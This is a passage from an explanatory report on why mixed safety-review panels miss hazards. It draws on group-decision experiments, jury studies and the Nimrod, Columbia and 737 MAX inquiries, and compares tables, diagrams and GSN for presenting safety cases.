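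Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that early preferences alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if members exchanged every fact. This is close to the failure rate for three members who each have a 25% chance of being right after seeing everything, since all three will be wrong about 42% of the time. But 93% of the real groups failed, so something in the discussions must account for much of the difference.

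One likely reason groups fail to pool what their members know is that members announce their preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people false reports of what their fellow members preferred. Of the participants who saw these reports, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who saw none. The reports made people less likely to solve it even when one of the reported preferences was for the right answer.

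If the nurse on the pump panel has already decided to approve the case, therefore, she might not change her mind when the engineer says that the pump keeps running. She could keep to her decision in good faith, by looking for reasons why the engineer's point did not matter.

### What helps

The 2010 study also tested whether face-to-face groups did better when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences. In this order, 40% of groups solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% when members stated their preferences first. This is one of the largest improvements from a simple rule, though most groups still failed.

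Nicholson and colleagues sort many other remedies by whether they brought out more facts, produced better decisions, or did both.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the group which member knows what | More facts and better decisions |
| Rank all the options instead of picking one | More facts and better decisions |
| Include a minority who disagree | More facts and better decisions |
| Train members to be vigilant about information | More facts |
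| Assign each member an option to defend | More facts, but no better decisions |
| Make the group accountable to outsiders | No improvement |
| Change the size of the group | No improvement |

The first remedy is to tell members who knows what, which gives them a transactive memory from the start. In a 1995 study by Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum, groups discussed a murder mystery. Members brought up more of the clues that only they had when everyone knew who had extra information about each suspect.

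Ranking is harder to apply to a safety review because a panel usually has only one system to approve or reject. The panel could instead rank the claims in the safety case from best to worst supported. This would at least make members discuss the claims they had passed over, but these experiments did not test this approach.

Staged disagreement has mixed results. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, had each member argue for a different option. Their groups discussed more facts of both kinds, but chose no better than groups that talked freely. A devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours, improved decisions in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a 2013 study by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon. It also caused more personal friction, and the researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the misleading facts are stronger.

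Discussion time has a less certain effect. James Larson and colleagues found in the 1990s that shared facts tend to come up early and unshared ones later, which suggests that groups should not stop too soon. But *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony* found no significant link between a discussion's length and its result. It also reports that larger groups typically talk for longer without raising a greater proportion of their unshared facts. Extra time may help only if members use it differently.

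A structured discussion gives groups a way to pool what their members know, for example by instructing members to share their information or by making sure that everyone takes part. Across 13 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between structure and information sharing. Specific instructions may work better than good intentions. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that made an "if-then" plan to review the advantages of the options they did not prefer before deciding did better than groups that only committed to reviewing them.

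Nicholson and colleagues tested a remedy in a hiring task. They asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, then work out why and what they could do about it. Groups that did this exercise, which resembles a premortem, exchanged information better and made better decisions. The pump panel could imagine that a patient had died on a night shift, which would give the nurse a reason to mention response times.

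### Tasks on which groups excel

Groups do much better on problems when one member can prove the answer to the others. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the solver must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only those cards could break the rule. Only 9% of students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

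Some members must have found the answer through discussion, because group size does not fully explain this result. If each member had a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, only about 40% of groups this size would include someone who could.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues reported a similar advantage in 2006. Students had to work out which digit each letter stood for by proposing sums in letters and seeing the results. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two people working alone. In Fischetti's report on the research, Laughlin suggests that problem-solving groups might also help at work and in the classroom.

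The psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1966 classification of group tasks explains much of the difference between these results and the hidden profiles. Ludwig lists five types in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* The table adds a safety-review task for each.

| Type | How members produce the group's result | Example from a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Their contributions add up | Each reviewer checks a different batch of alarm records |
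| Compensatory | They vote or average their answers | They average three estimates of the time it takes to answer an alarm |
| Conjunctive | All of them must succeed at the same thing | Every reviewer must be able to explain the main argument |
| Disjunctive | The group adopts the best individual answer | One reviewer finds an error in a calculation and shows it to the others |
| Complementary | They do different parts and combine them | They put three facts together and find the night-time flaw |

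Logic puzzles are largely disjunctive, meaning that a group succeeds if one member does. According to Laughlin, a correct member can win over the rest if the group has enough information, the others can recognise the right answer, and the correct member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A reviewer who finds a wrong sum in a safety case can usually meet these conditions.

In a hidden profile, members hold complementary information and none of them starts with the answer, so the group has to assemble it before anyone can demonstrate it. A vote does not solve this problem. Majorities tend to be more accurate than individuals when members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, but the members of a hidden-profile group have all read the same misleading facts, so they tend to make the same mistake.

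Finding the pump's flaw starts as a complementary task, but once members have shared all three facts, anyone can show that six minutes is longer than five. Groups may search harder for such a flaw if they believe the facts contain a definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery and others that they did not. When the critical clues were unshared, the groups that expected a solution were more likely to find the culprit. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch likewise found a weaker bias towards shared facts on tasks with a provable answer (0.62) than on matters of judgment (0.86). "How long can an over-infusion last at night?" may therefore be a better question for the pump panel than "Is the pump acceptably safe?"

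### Juries and technical evidence

Jurors must reach a joint finding on evidence they may not fully understand, so researchers have examined whether deliberation improves their comprehension. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a re-enacted murder trial to mock juries of twelve. Individual jurors remembered about 60% of the facts in evidence and less than 30% of the judge's instructions. Collectively, the juries remembered about 90% of the facts and 80% of the instructions, counting anything that at least one juror remembered. These collective figures measure the information available to the juries, and the hidden-profile experiments give reason to doubt that they used it all.

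In *Are Twelve Heads Better than One?* (1989), Phoebe Ellsworth studied what mock juries said while deliberating. Jurors usually corrected each other's mistakes about the facts, but deliberation did not noticeably improve their understanding of the law. This may be because several jurors had heard the same testimony and could confirm what was said, while none could prove what a legal term meant. Reviewers on a safety panel may similarly be able to correct a colleague who misquotes the report, but not one who misunderstands a concept such as independent failures.

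For *Science in the Jury Box* (2011), Valerie Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock robbery trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA, a type of DNA that relatives on the mother's side share. The jurors then deliberated in groups of eight. Deliberation modestly improved their comprehension, and jurors with more education in science and mathematics understood more. But some still misjudged what a match proved, for example by treating it as worthless because other people could have the same DNA type. Deliberation seems to have helped jurors understand what the experts had said more than it helped them reason from it.

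Jurors may also rely on an expert's credentials when they cannot judge the evidence. In a 1996 experiment, Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's illness. The witness with stronger credentials was more persuasive only when the testimony was complex.

### Students and standing committees

Most hidden-profile experiments use students who meet once, have little at stake and must work from memory because the experimenter takes their papers away. A safety committee can keep the report on the table, meet again and ask for more evidence. Its members also know their private facts from years of practice, so they can explain and defend them. But experience can make a fact seem too obvious to mention, and nobody tells reviewers which of their facts the others lack.

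Groups probably pool information better when their members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, compared groups of strangers with groups that included people who knew each other. Strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit in a mystery when everyone had all the clues. When not everyone had the critical clues, groups with familiar members did best, because they pooled their information while strangers just added up their opinions. A standing committee should therefore have an advantage over the typical experimental group, but a panel assembled for one review may not.

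Experts have this problem too. Larson, Caryn Christensen and colleagues gave members of small hospital teams, each with doctors and a medical student, different information about the same patients. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that, in this line of work, clinical teams misdiagnosed hidden-profile cases significantly more often than control cases. These teams had professional training and a realistic task, so the problem cannot be due only to students who don't care about the answer.

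The same research gives some reason to think a good chair can help. In a 1996 study, the senior doctor who led each team repeated more of the case information than the others did, and repeated unshared facts at an increasing rate as the discussion went on. On the pump panel, a chair who kept returning to the nurse's six minutes would give the engineer and the pharmacologist more than one chance to see how that fact affected their own conclusions.

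## How have real safety reviews gone wrong?

In experiments, researchers hand out the facts, so they know which group member held each one. After a real safety review, usually nobody can tell who knew what unless an accident leads to an inquiry. Three official inquiries, into a British military aircraft, the space shuttle Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, were detailed enough to trace where decisive facts went missing.

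### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a patient has died on a night shift at a hospital that bought the infusion pump. An investigator could find any of the following.

| Kind of failure | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Members did not comprehend the text | The makers reported that alarms can take six minutes to answer at night, but a reviewer took this for the time needed to repair the pump |
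| Members did not combine what they knew | Each of the three reviewers knew one of the facts, and they never put them together |
| The text left the fact out | The makers had a log of slow answers at night but reported only the daytime trial |
| Someone knew the fact and overrode it | The panel explained the danger, and the hospital's managers bought the pump anyway to save money |

A clearer report would help the reviewer who misread the six minutes, but it wouldn't stop managers who understood the danger from accepting it. Real cases usually involve more than one kind of failure, and some involve people who didn't do their job.

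### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official review. In the summary of his 2009 report, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air.

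The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the hot duct in about 1969, added another section in about 1979, and installed a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. A reviewer therefore had to consider the fuel system and the hot-air system together to see the risk.

In 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team completed it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

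BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

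Nobody had properly assessed hazard H73, so even an excellent reader could not have learned from the reports how serious it was. But anyone who opened them could have seen that much of the work was unfinished. Clearer writing would not have helped the people who signed without reading, because the problem was poor diligence and incentives rather than misunderstanding. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. He also describes a defence organisation distracted by a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

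The people involved may also have failed to combine their knowledge. Haddon-Cave criticises the project team for not involving the aircraft's operators enough in BAE Systems' work. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and he thinks this should have been a "wake up call". It is less clear whether any operator knew something that would have changed the rating of H73.

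### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. Footage from the ground did not show how bad the damage was. According to the official account reproduced by Spaceflight Now, three camera sites could film at least part of the event. One lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one recorded only the upper side of the wing.

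A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors therefore had to estimate the damage. They used Crater, a model for predicting how deeply small debris would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could go all the way through a tile. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated the damage in earlier tests. Those tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large.

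Boeing engineers included both volumes on a slide they prepared for the briefing. They wrote in the title that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model erred on the safe side, and put the comparison of sizes in the last line. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the slide in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of the official report, and thought a senior manager could easily read it without realising that lives were at risk. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, called the Board's criticism of the slide "astonishing" and took it as a sign that members were fed up with NASA's PowerPoint presentations.

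The senior managers who ran the mission heard a short spoken summary of the engineers' analysis. The Board found that the managers never received a full account of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties. The slide was easy to misunderstand, and the spoken summary left out information that a careful reader could have found on the slide.

The engineering team did not use all of its relevant experience. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult colleagues in California who had more experience with the model. A list of who knows what might have prevented this failure to combine knowledge.

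But nobody at NASA knew how large the hole was, and the Board later found that tools such as Crater were inadequate for working it out, according to the list of its findings in Spaceflight Now. Engineers and their colleagues made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but they needed the pictures to prove that the wing was damaged. This put the burden of proof on those who feared that the shuttle was unsafe, whereas safety cases are supposed to put it on those who claim that a system is safe.

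Even without understanding Crater, the managers could tell that their engineers wanted a closer look. Their refusal was a failure of authority, because they used their power to decide to override a doubt they knew about.

### The flight control software of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator's own review of the aircraft, lists two design problems with the software. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it could reset and repeat the same command.

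The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft's flight controls. The FAA had requested the review from a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA. Boeing first designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to act at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. Christopher Hart, who chaired the team, wrote that MCAS had gone from a relatively benign system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, because Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case.

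The text therefore left out the software version that airlines would fly. Information about MCAS was also spread among groups that had little contact with one another.

| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | The low-speed design and its flight tests | A safety analysis of MCAS as a complete function |
| FAA engineers who assessed the design | Some briefings, and descriptions spread over several documents | Key details, such as which sensors fed MCAS and how far it could move the stabilizer |
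| FAA board that assessed pilot training | A draft manual from which Boeing had removed the description of MCAS | The details of MCAS, and any sign that they were missing |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the training board could not have known it had too little information. A board that doesn't know this has no reason to ask for more, much as the pump panel's engineer had no reason to ask about night shifts.

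Boeing's assumptions about pilots show how a number can lose its context when it passes from one field to another. Under FAA guidance for test flights, pilots often allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, and Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily correct this. But a test pilot knows which failure is coming. The team found no studies that supported the guidance, and it cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected.

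Boeing also reasoned that several mistaken activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each before the next. It gave too little weight to the other warnings a faulty sensor could set off, which could distract the crew from the moving stabilizer. An engineer could get the stabilizer's speed right, but judging whether a crew could realistically respond in four seconds required a specialist in human behaviour, and the FAA had very few of them.

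Boeing and the FAA therefore both missed a flaw that crossed fields of expertise. Boeing had analysed what would happen if one angle sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. Because it had already rated this combination as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so it missed the danger of one false reading alone. The team thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal analysis of the new use of the stabilizer if they had known all the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

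According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA "lacked the expertise to understand" the plane's flight-control software. The review team's findings were more qualified. It reported that some FAA engineers had limited experience and that the office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. But it also found that FAA staff would not have learned key details from the documents, so even a better-trained reader would have had trouble learning about the software from them. The main failures were that the documents left facts out and that people did not combine what they knew.

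The team also found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA, along with internal procedures that discouraged them from contacting the regulator directly. These problems of authority and incentives may have made it harder for facts to reach the people who needed them, but the team did not trace a specific decision about MCAS to them.

The FAA had also asked the reviewers to consider maintenance, but they had no maintenance specialist and said they could not judge it.

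### An objection before any accident

Reviews that prevent an accident rarely lead to an inquiry, so it is harder to find out how they succeeded. One fairly well-documented example is the review of the EPR, a nuclear reactor designed by the French company Areva. Control systems run the reactor in normal operation, and separate safety systems should take over if something goes wrong. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators objected that the two were too closely connected. In a statement quoted by Energy Daily, they explained that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it.

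The regulators had already raised the matter separately. Areva told Nuclear Engineering International that the Finnish regulator first asked questions in December 2008. The British regulator made it a formal issue in April 2009 in the letter *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), and the French regulator followed in October. In November the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which describes their concerns as "broadly similar". The OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, traces this statement to a meeting of the French regulator's advisory committee.

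The design changed as a result. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that the British regulator closed the issue after Areva and the French electricity company EDF addressed its concerns.

The fault lay between two systems, and someone who checked only one of them could have missed it. But the case is weaker evidence that people from different fields pooled their knowledge. According to the British letter, the fault was found by assessors of control and instrumentation, a single specialty that covers both systems. The three regulators may have had similar specialists who each noticed the same problem. Their success suggests that it helps to make one reviewer responsible for the connection between two parts of a design. A general principle also helped, because the regulators could ask whether the two systems were independent without first imagining a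 particular accident.

Areva maintained that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and that it was adapting the design to local standards. No EPR ran with the original design, so nobody can say whether the connections would have caused an accident.

### What accident inquiries can and cannot establish

Reviews that preceded accidents are a biased sample of safety reviews. Many other reviews with scattered documents and hurried readers may have ended without harm, either because the system was safe or by luck. The three accidents therefore show how a review can fail, but not how often reviews fail or which kind of failure is most common.

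Investigators also judge a review knowing that an accident followed. H73 was one of many hazards in the Nimrod's safety case, and it stands out now because XV230 burned. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later, according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The 737 MAX team likewise believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Both judgments are plausible, but neither can be tested. Some criticisms depend less on hindsight, such as the criticism that QinetiQ should have read the reports before signing them off.

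Misunderstandings are also harder for an inquiry to detect than some other failures. An investigator can establish from the files that a page is missing or that a manager refused a request. The files seldom show how a reader understood a paragraph, because nobody asked at the time. Poor comprehension may therefore have contributed more to the events than its small part in these three accounts suggests.

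### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Some critics think that the safety case itself encourages people to overlook dangers, because its writers set out to show that a system is safe. The best-known is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose main papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she raises and notes that her criticisms are similar to Haddon-Cave's.

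Confirmation bias could affect reviewers as well as authors. In a 2014 online discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator's job is to challenge them. A mixed committee might be particularly exposed because its members all start from the same favourable document, like the groups in hidden-profile experiments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

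The Nimrod is the critics' main example. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave himself recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to write them itself, keep them focused and proportionate, and call them "Risk Cases". He criticised safety cases again in a speech to the nuclear industry, listing prior assumptions of safety among their faults (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

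Defenders of safety cases reject some of these criticisms and accept others. Wilkinson, in a review of Leveson's paper, objects that it gives too much attention to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who found benefits. He grants that there is no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* answers that a good safety case must also examine why the system might be *unsafe*.

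Another reply is that other methods of approval should suffer from the same bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, part of the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation's delegated certifiers, who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, did not "suffer from it in spades". A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors.

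The 737 MAX complicates Ladkin's argument. Under a system of delegated approval, Boeing showed that the aircraft complied with regulations and did not have to argue for its safety in a single safety case. Yet the international team had the impression that Boeing used its hazard reports to document a design it had already settled on, rather than to look for new dangers. Delegated certifiers therefore also had the problem Ladkin had in mind. This supports his wider point, because engineers with no safety case to write still looked too little for evidence against their own design.

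## What makes a safety case clear to mixed readers?

The engineers who briefed NASA's managers about Columbia put the size of the foam in the last line of a slide with a reassuring title. Safety case writers make similar choices about every fact, such as whether to put it in a sentence, a table or a diagram, how to word its uncertainty, and how much of it to explain to readers from other fields. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on people who read alone and on documents much simpler than a whole safety case.

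### Tables and diagrams of risk

The largest experiments come from computer security, where specialists write risk assessments that managers and developers then have to use. These assessments show which threats could exploit which weaknesses, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. Industry mostly presents them in tables, while academics tend to recommend diagrams. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested which format helps readers more.

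The table came from an American government standard and the diagram from CORAS, a notation that uses arrows to join icons for threats, weaknesses and so on. Both contained the same information. Each row of the table described one complete attack, so similar attacks repeated much of the same text, whereas the diagram showed each threat once with several arrows leading from it. Readers had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a particular incident could harm.

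Precision and recall measure different mistakes in the answers. Precision is the share of the items in an answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the answer includes. Suppose a hospital's risk table lists four causes of over-infusion. A nurse names three causes, and two of them are right. Her precision is 2/3, or 67%, and her recall is 2/4, or 50%. She could get perfect recall by copying out everything in the table, but her precision would be poor. Researchers often combine the two in the F-measure, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 57% in this case.

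In the first study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used either a table or a diagram. In the second, 83 students in Italy used both, one for a healthcare network and the other for an online bank. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, then tested 61 professionals with an average of almost ten years' work experience. The researchers suspected that the table's column headings had given it an unfair advantage, so they added a diagram with text labels in place of icons.

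| Readers | Measure | Table | Diagram with labels | Diagram with icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Precision | 86% | Not tested | 80% |
| 69 students | Recall | 89% | Not tested | 73% |
| 83 students | Precision | 92% | Not tested | 82% |
| 83 students | Recall | 88% | Not tested | 68% |
| 61 professionals | Precision | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| 61 professionals | Recall | 92% | 77% | 62% |

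The students who used diagrams mostly named correct items but left more out than those who used tables. For a safety reviewer, missing items (low recall) is more dangerous than listing wrong ones (low precision), because nobody will discuss a hazard that isn't listed. Labels helped the professionals. Labunets and colleagues judged the labelled diagram equivalent to the table on precision, but people who used the table still had clearly better recall.

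Tables kept their advantage over diagrams on harder questions, which require following several links. Labunets and colleagues rated each question by adding up its clues, relationships and judgments. For example, one question asks for the lowest consequence of the incidents that a hacker can cause and that advice to customers can mitigate. It scores five, with two clues, two relationships and one judgment. In the second student study, 80% of the answers from tables reached the overall median for recall on the harder questions, compared with 23% of the answers from diagrams. Labunets and colleagues suggest that a table can also capture relationships that run in a line. A reader can follow an attack from threat to consequence by reading across a row.

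The study of professionals had a serious flaw. Five of the 12 questions given to people with diagrams used names from the table. The researchers discarded those questions for everyone, but the faulty wording may still have confused people as they answered the rest.

All three studies also tested only whether readers could find information. Readers did not have to judge whether an argument was sound or work out what would change if a premise failed, both of which are part of understanding a safety report. The results are good evidence for putting hazards and assumptions in tables, but weaker evidence about how to present the argument, in which one claim may depend on several branches of reasoning.

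Labunets and colleagues review earlier experiments comparing text with diagrams, which had mixed results. Stålhane and Sindre found that people identified more threats from user behaviour when they worked from text, and more threats from a system's internal workings when they worked from sequence diagrams. Ottensooser and colleagues found that everyone understood written descriptions of a business process well, but only students who already knew the notation understood the diagrams well. This matters for a mixed committee, where an engineer may have used GSN diagrams for years and a nurse may never have seen one.

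### Requirements with their assumptions written out

A reader can also find the right sentence and misunderstand it. *Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN* (Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2016) examines a NASA standard for computers that control hazards on the International Space Station. One clause requires these computers to start up in a known safe state. A reader could take this to mean that the system must be safe once it has finished starting up. The clause is also meant to cover start-up itself, from the moment the power is switched on, but only people with experience of earlier projects would know that.

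The researchers rewrote the clauses in GSN and added what engineers had learned from building a Japanese laboratory module and a cargo spacecraft. The start-up clause now had separate goals for the start-up period and for abnormal starts. It also required everyone involved to agree on what "safe state" meant for their system.

Twenty technical staff of the Japanese space agency then reviewed an invented hazard report with deliberate errors. Ten used the GSN version and ten used only the original text. They had up to 40 minutes to find and correct four problems. The group with the original text solved 1.9 on average. Kakimoto and colleagues report the GSN group's average as 2.4 in one place and 2.78 in another, and the improvement as 26% in the Japanese text but 23% in the English abstract. The GSN group did better by all of these figures but took 14% longer.

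The two groups also differed in how well they judged their own work. Staff with the original text tended to rate themselves more highly, although they found fewer errors. Their ratings had little relationship to their scores, with correlations of −0.25 for finding errors and 0.15 for correcting them. In the GSN group, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.66. These figures are rough because each group had only ten people, but they fit what happened on the pump panel, where each reviewer filled a gap in the report with a guess and felt sure of the result.

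The GSN version differed from the original in content as well as notation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If the researchers had written the hidden assumptions in plain sentences, the staff might have done just as well.

### Safety standards as text and as models

José Luis de la Vara's team gave students short extracts from safety standards for aircraft and railway software, either as the original text or as diagrams of linked boxes with the same content. The students had to identify what the standards required.

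*Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?* (de la Vara, Marín et al., 2016) reports a pilot that compared how well 15 students understood safety standards from diagrams and from text. Their average F-measure was 0.58 with the diagrams and 0.57 with the text, and they worked less efficiently with the diagrams. But most of those who started with diagrams got one question wrong, about when a requirement applies. The standards answer it in a compact table, while students using the diagrams had to trace a path through 14 to 17 boxes. Without that question, the diagrams had a 15% advantage.

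*An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, with 16 students. Effectiveness was 17% higher with diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant, and seven students disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. The researchers suggest combining diagrams with tables, which fits the pilot's result but still needs to be tested.

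### One argument in five kinds of text

In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway rewrote one GSN argument about a control system in five kinds of text for people who, like him, find diagrams confusing or unappealing. The pump fragment would look like this in his five styles.

| Style | The pump fragment |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | Any over-infusion ends before the dose becomes harmful, because the alarm sounds at once and the over-infusion ends within two minutes of it. We know this from a bench test and a ward trial. |
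| Structured prose | We establish the **claim** that any over-infusion ends before the dose becomes harmful. To do so we establish two **sub-claims**: (1) the alarm sounds at once, and (2) the over-infusion ends within two minutes of it. The **evidence** for (1) is a bench test, and for (2) a ward trial. |
| Outline | **Claim 1:** Any over-infusion ends before the dose becomes harmful. **Claim 1.1:** The alarm sounds at once. **Evidence 1.1:** Bench test. **Claim 1.2:** The over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm. **Evidence 1.2:** Ward trial. |
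| Proof | 1. The alarm sounds at once. *Reason: bench test.* 2. The over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm. *Reason: ward trial.* 3. Any over-infusion ends before the dose becomes harmful. *Reason: 1 and 2.* |
| LISP, after a programming language | `(claim DoseSafe (claim AlarmSounds (evidence BenchTest)) (claim EndsInTwo (evidence WardTrial)))` |

The proof style may be best for finding gaps, because the writer has to give a reason for every line. Here the writer would have to add the patient's time limit, which is also missing from the GSN version. Holloway's own proof lists the highest acceptable probability of each hazard on a separate numbered line. The LISP style suits software, but a nurse would probably struggle with the brackets and abbreviations.

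Holloway had not evaluated any of the five. He thinks a fair experiment would be very difficult to design, partly because researchers would first have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince readers of something true or to convince them of something false. He guesses that engineers will eventually use mainly text, with diagrams as an aid, since lawyers and philosophers have long argued in prose.

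### Does the notation change the argument?

A notation might also affect what the writer thinks to include. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether a safety case's notation influences the structure of its argument. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), he cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

He also reports that his company, BlackBerry QNX, prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version, the company asked engineers to record every reason to think the system was *unsafe* and then try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the company had missed.

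One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on new code. Programmers had always said yes when colleagues asked whether they followed this process. The colleagues then asked whether anyone could think of a time when it was not followed, and some programmers remembered that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good chance to mention it. The makers of the pump could similarly ask a nurse whether she could think of a shift on which nobody would answer an alarm within two minutes.

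This is one company's account of one product, with no comparison group. Another ordinary review might also have found some of the problems. The company kept using GSN, so any benefit came from the questions rather than from abandoning the notation.

### What practitioners say about communication

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine developers, analysts, government assessors and researchers for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of safety cases helps developers and assessors communicate. One assessor described a safety case as a way to present a design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it".

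The interviewees rated size as the biggest problem, because large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams. Five advised adding text and tables. One analyst used small GSN diagrams to show why a passage or table was included and what it was meant to justify. A developer recommended discussing the case with a varied team that included people who do not write software.

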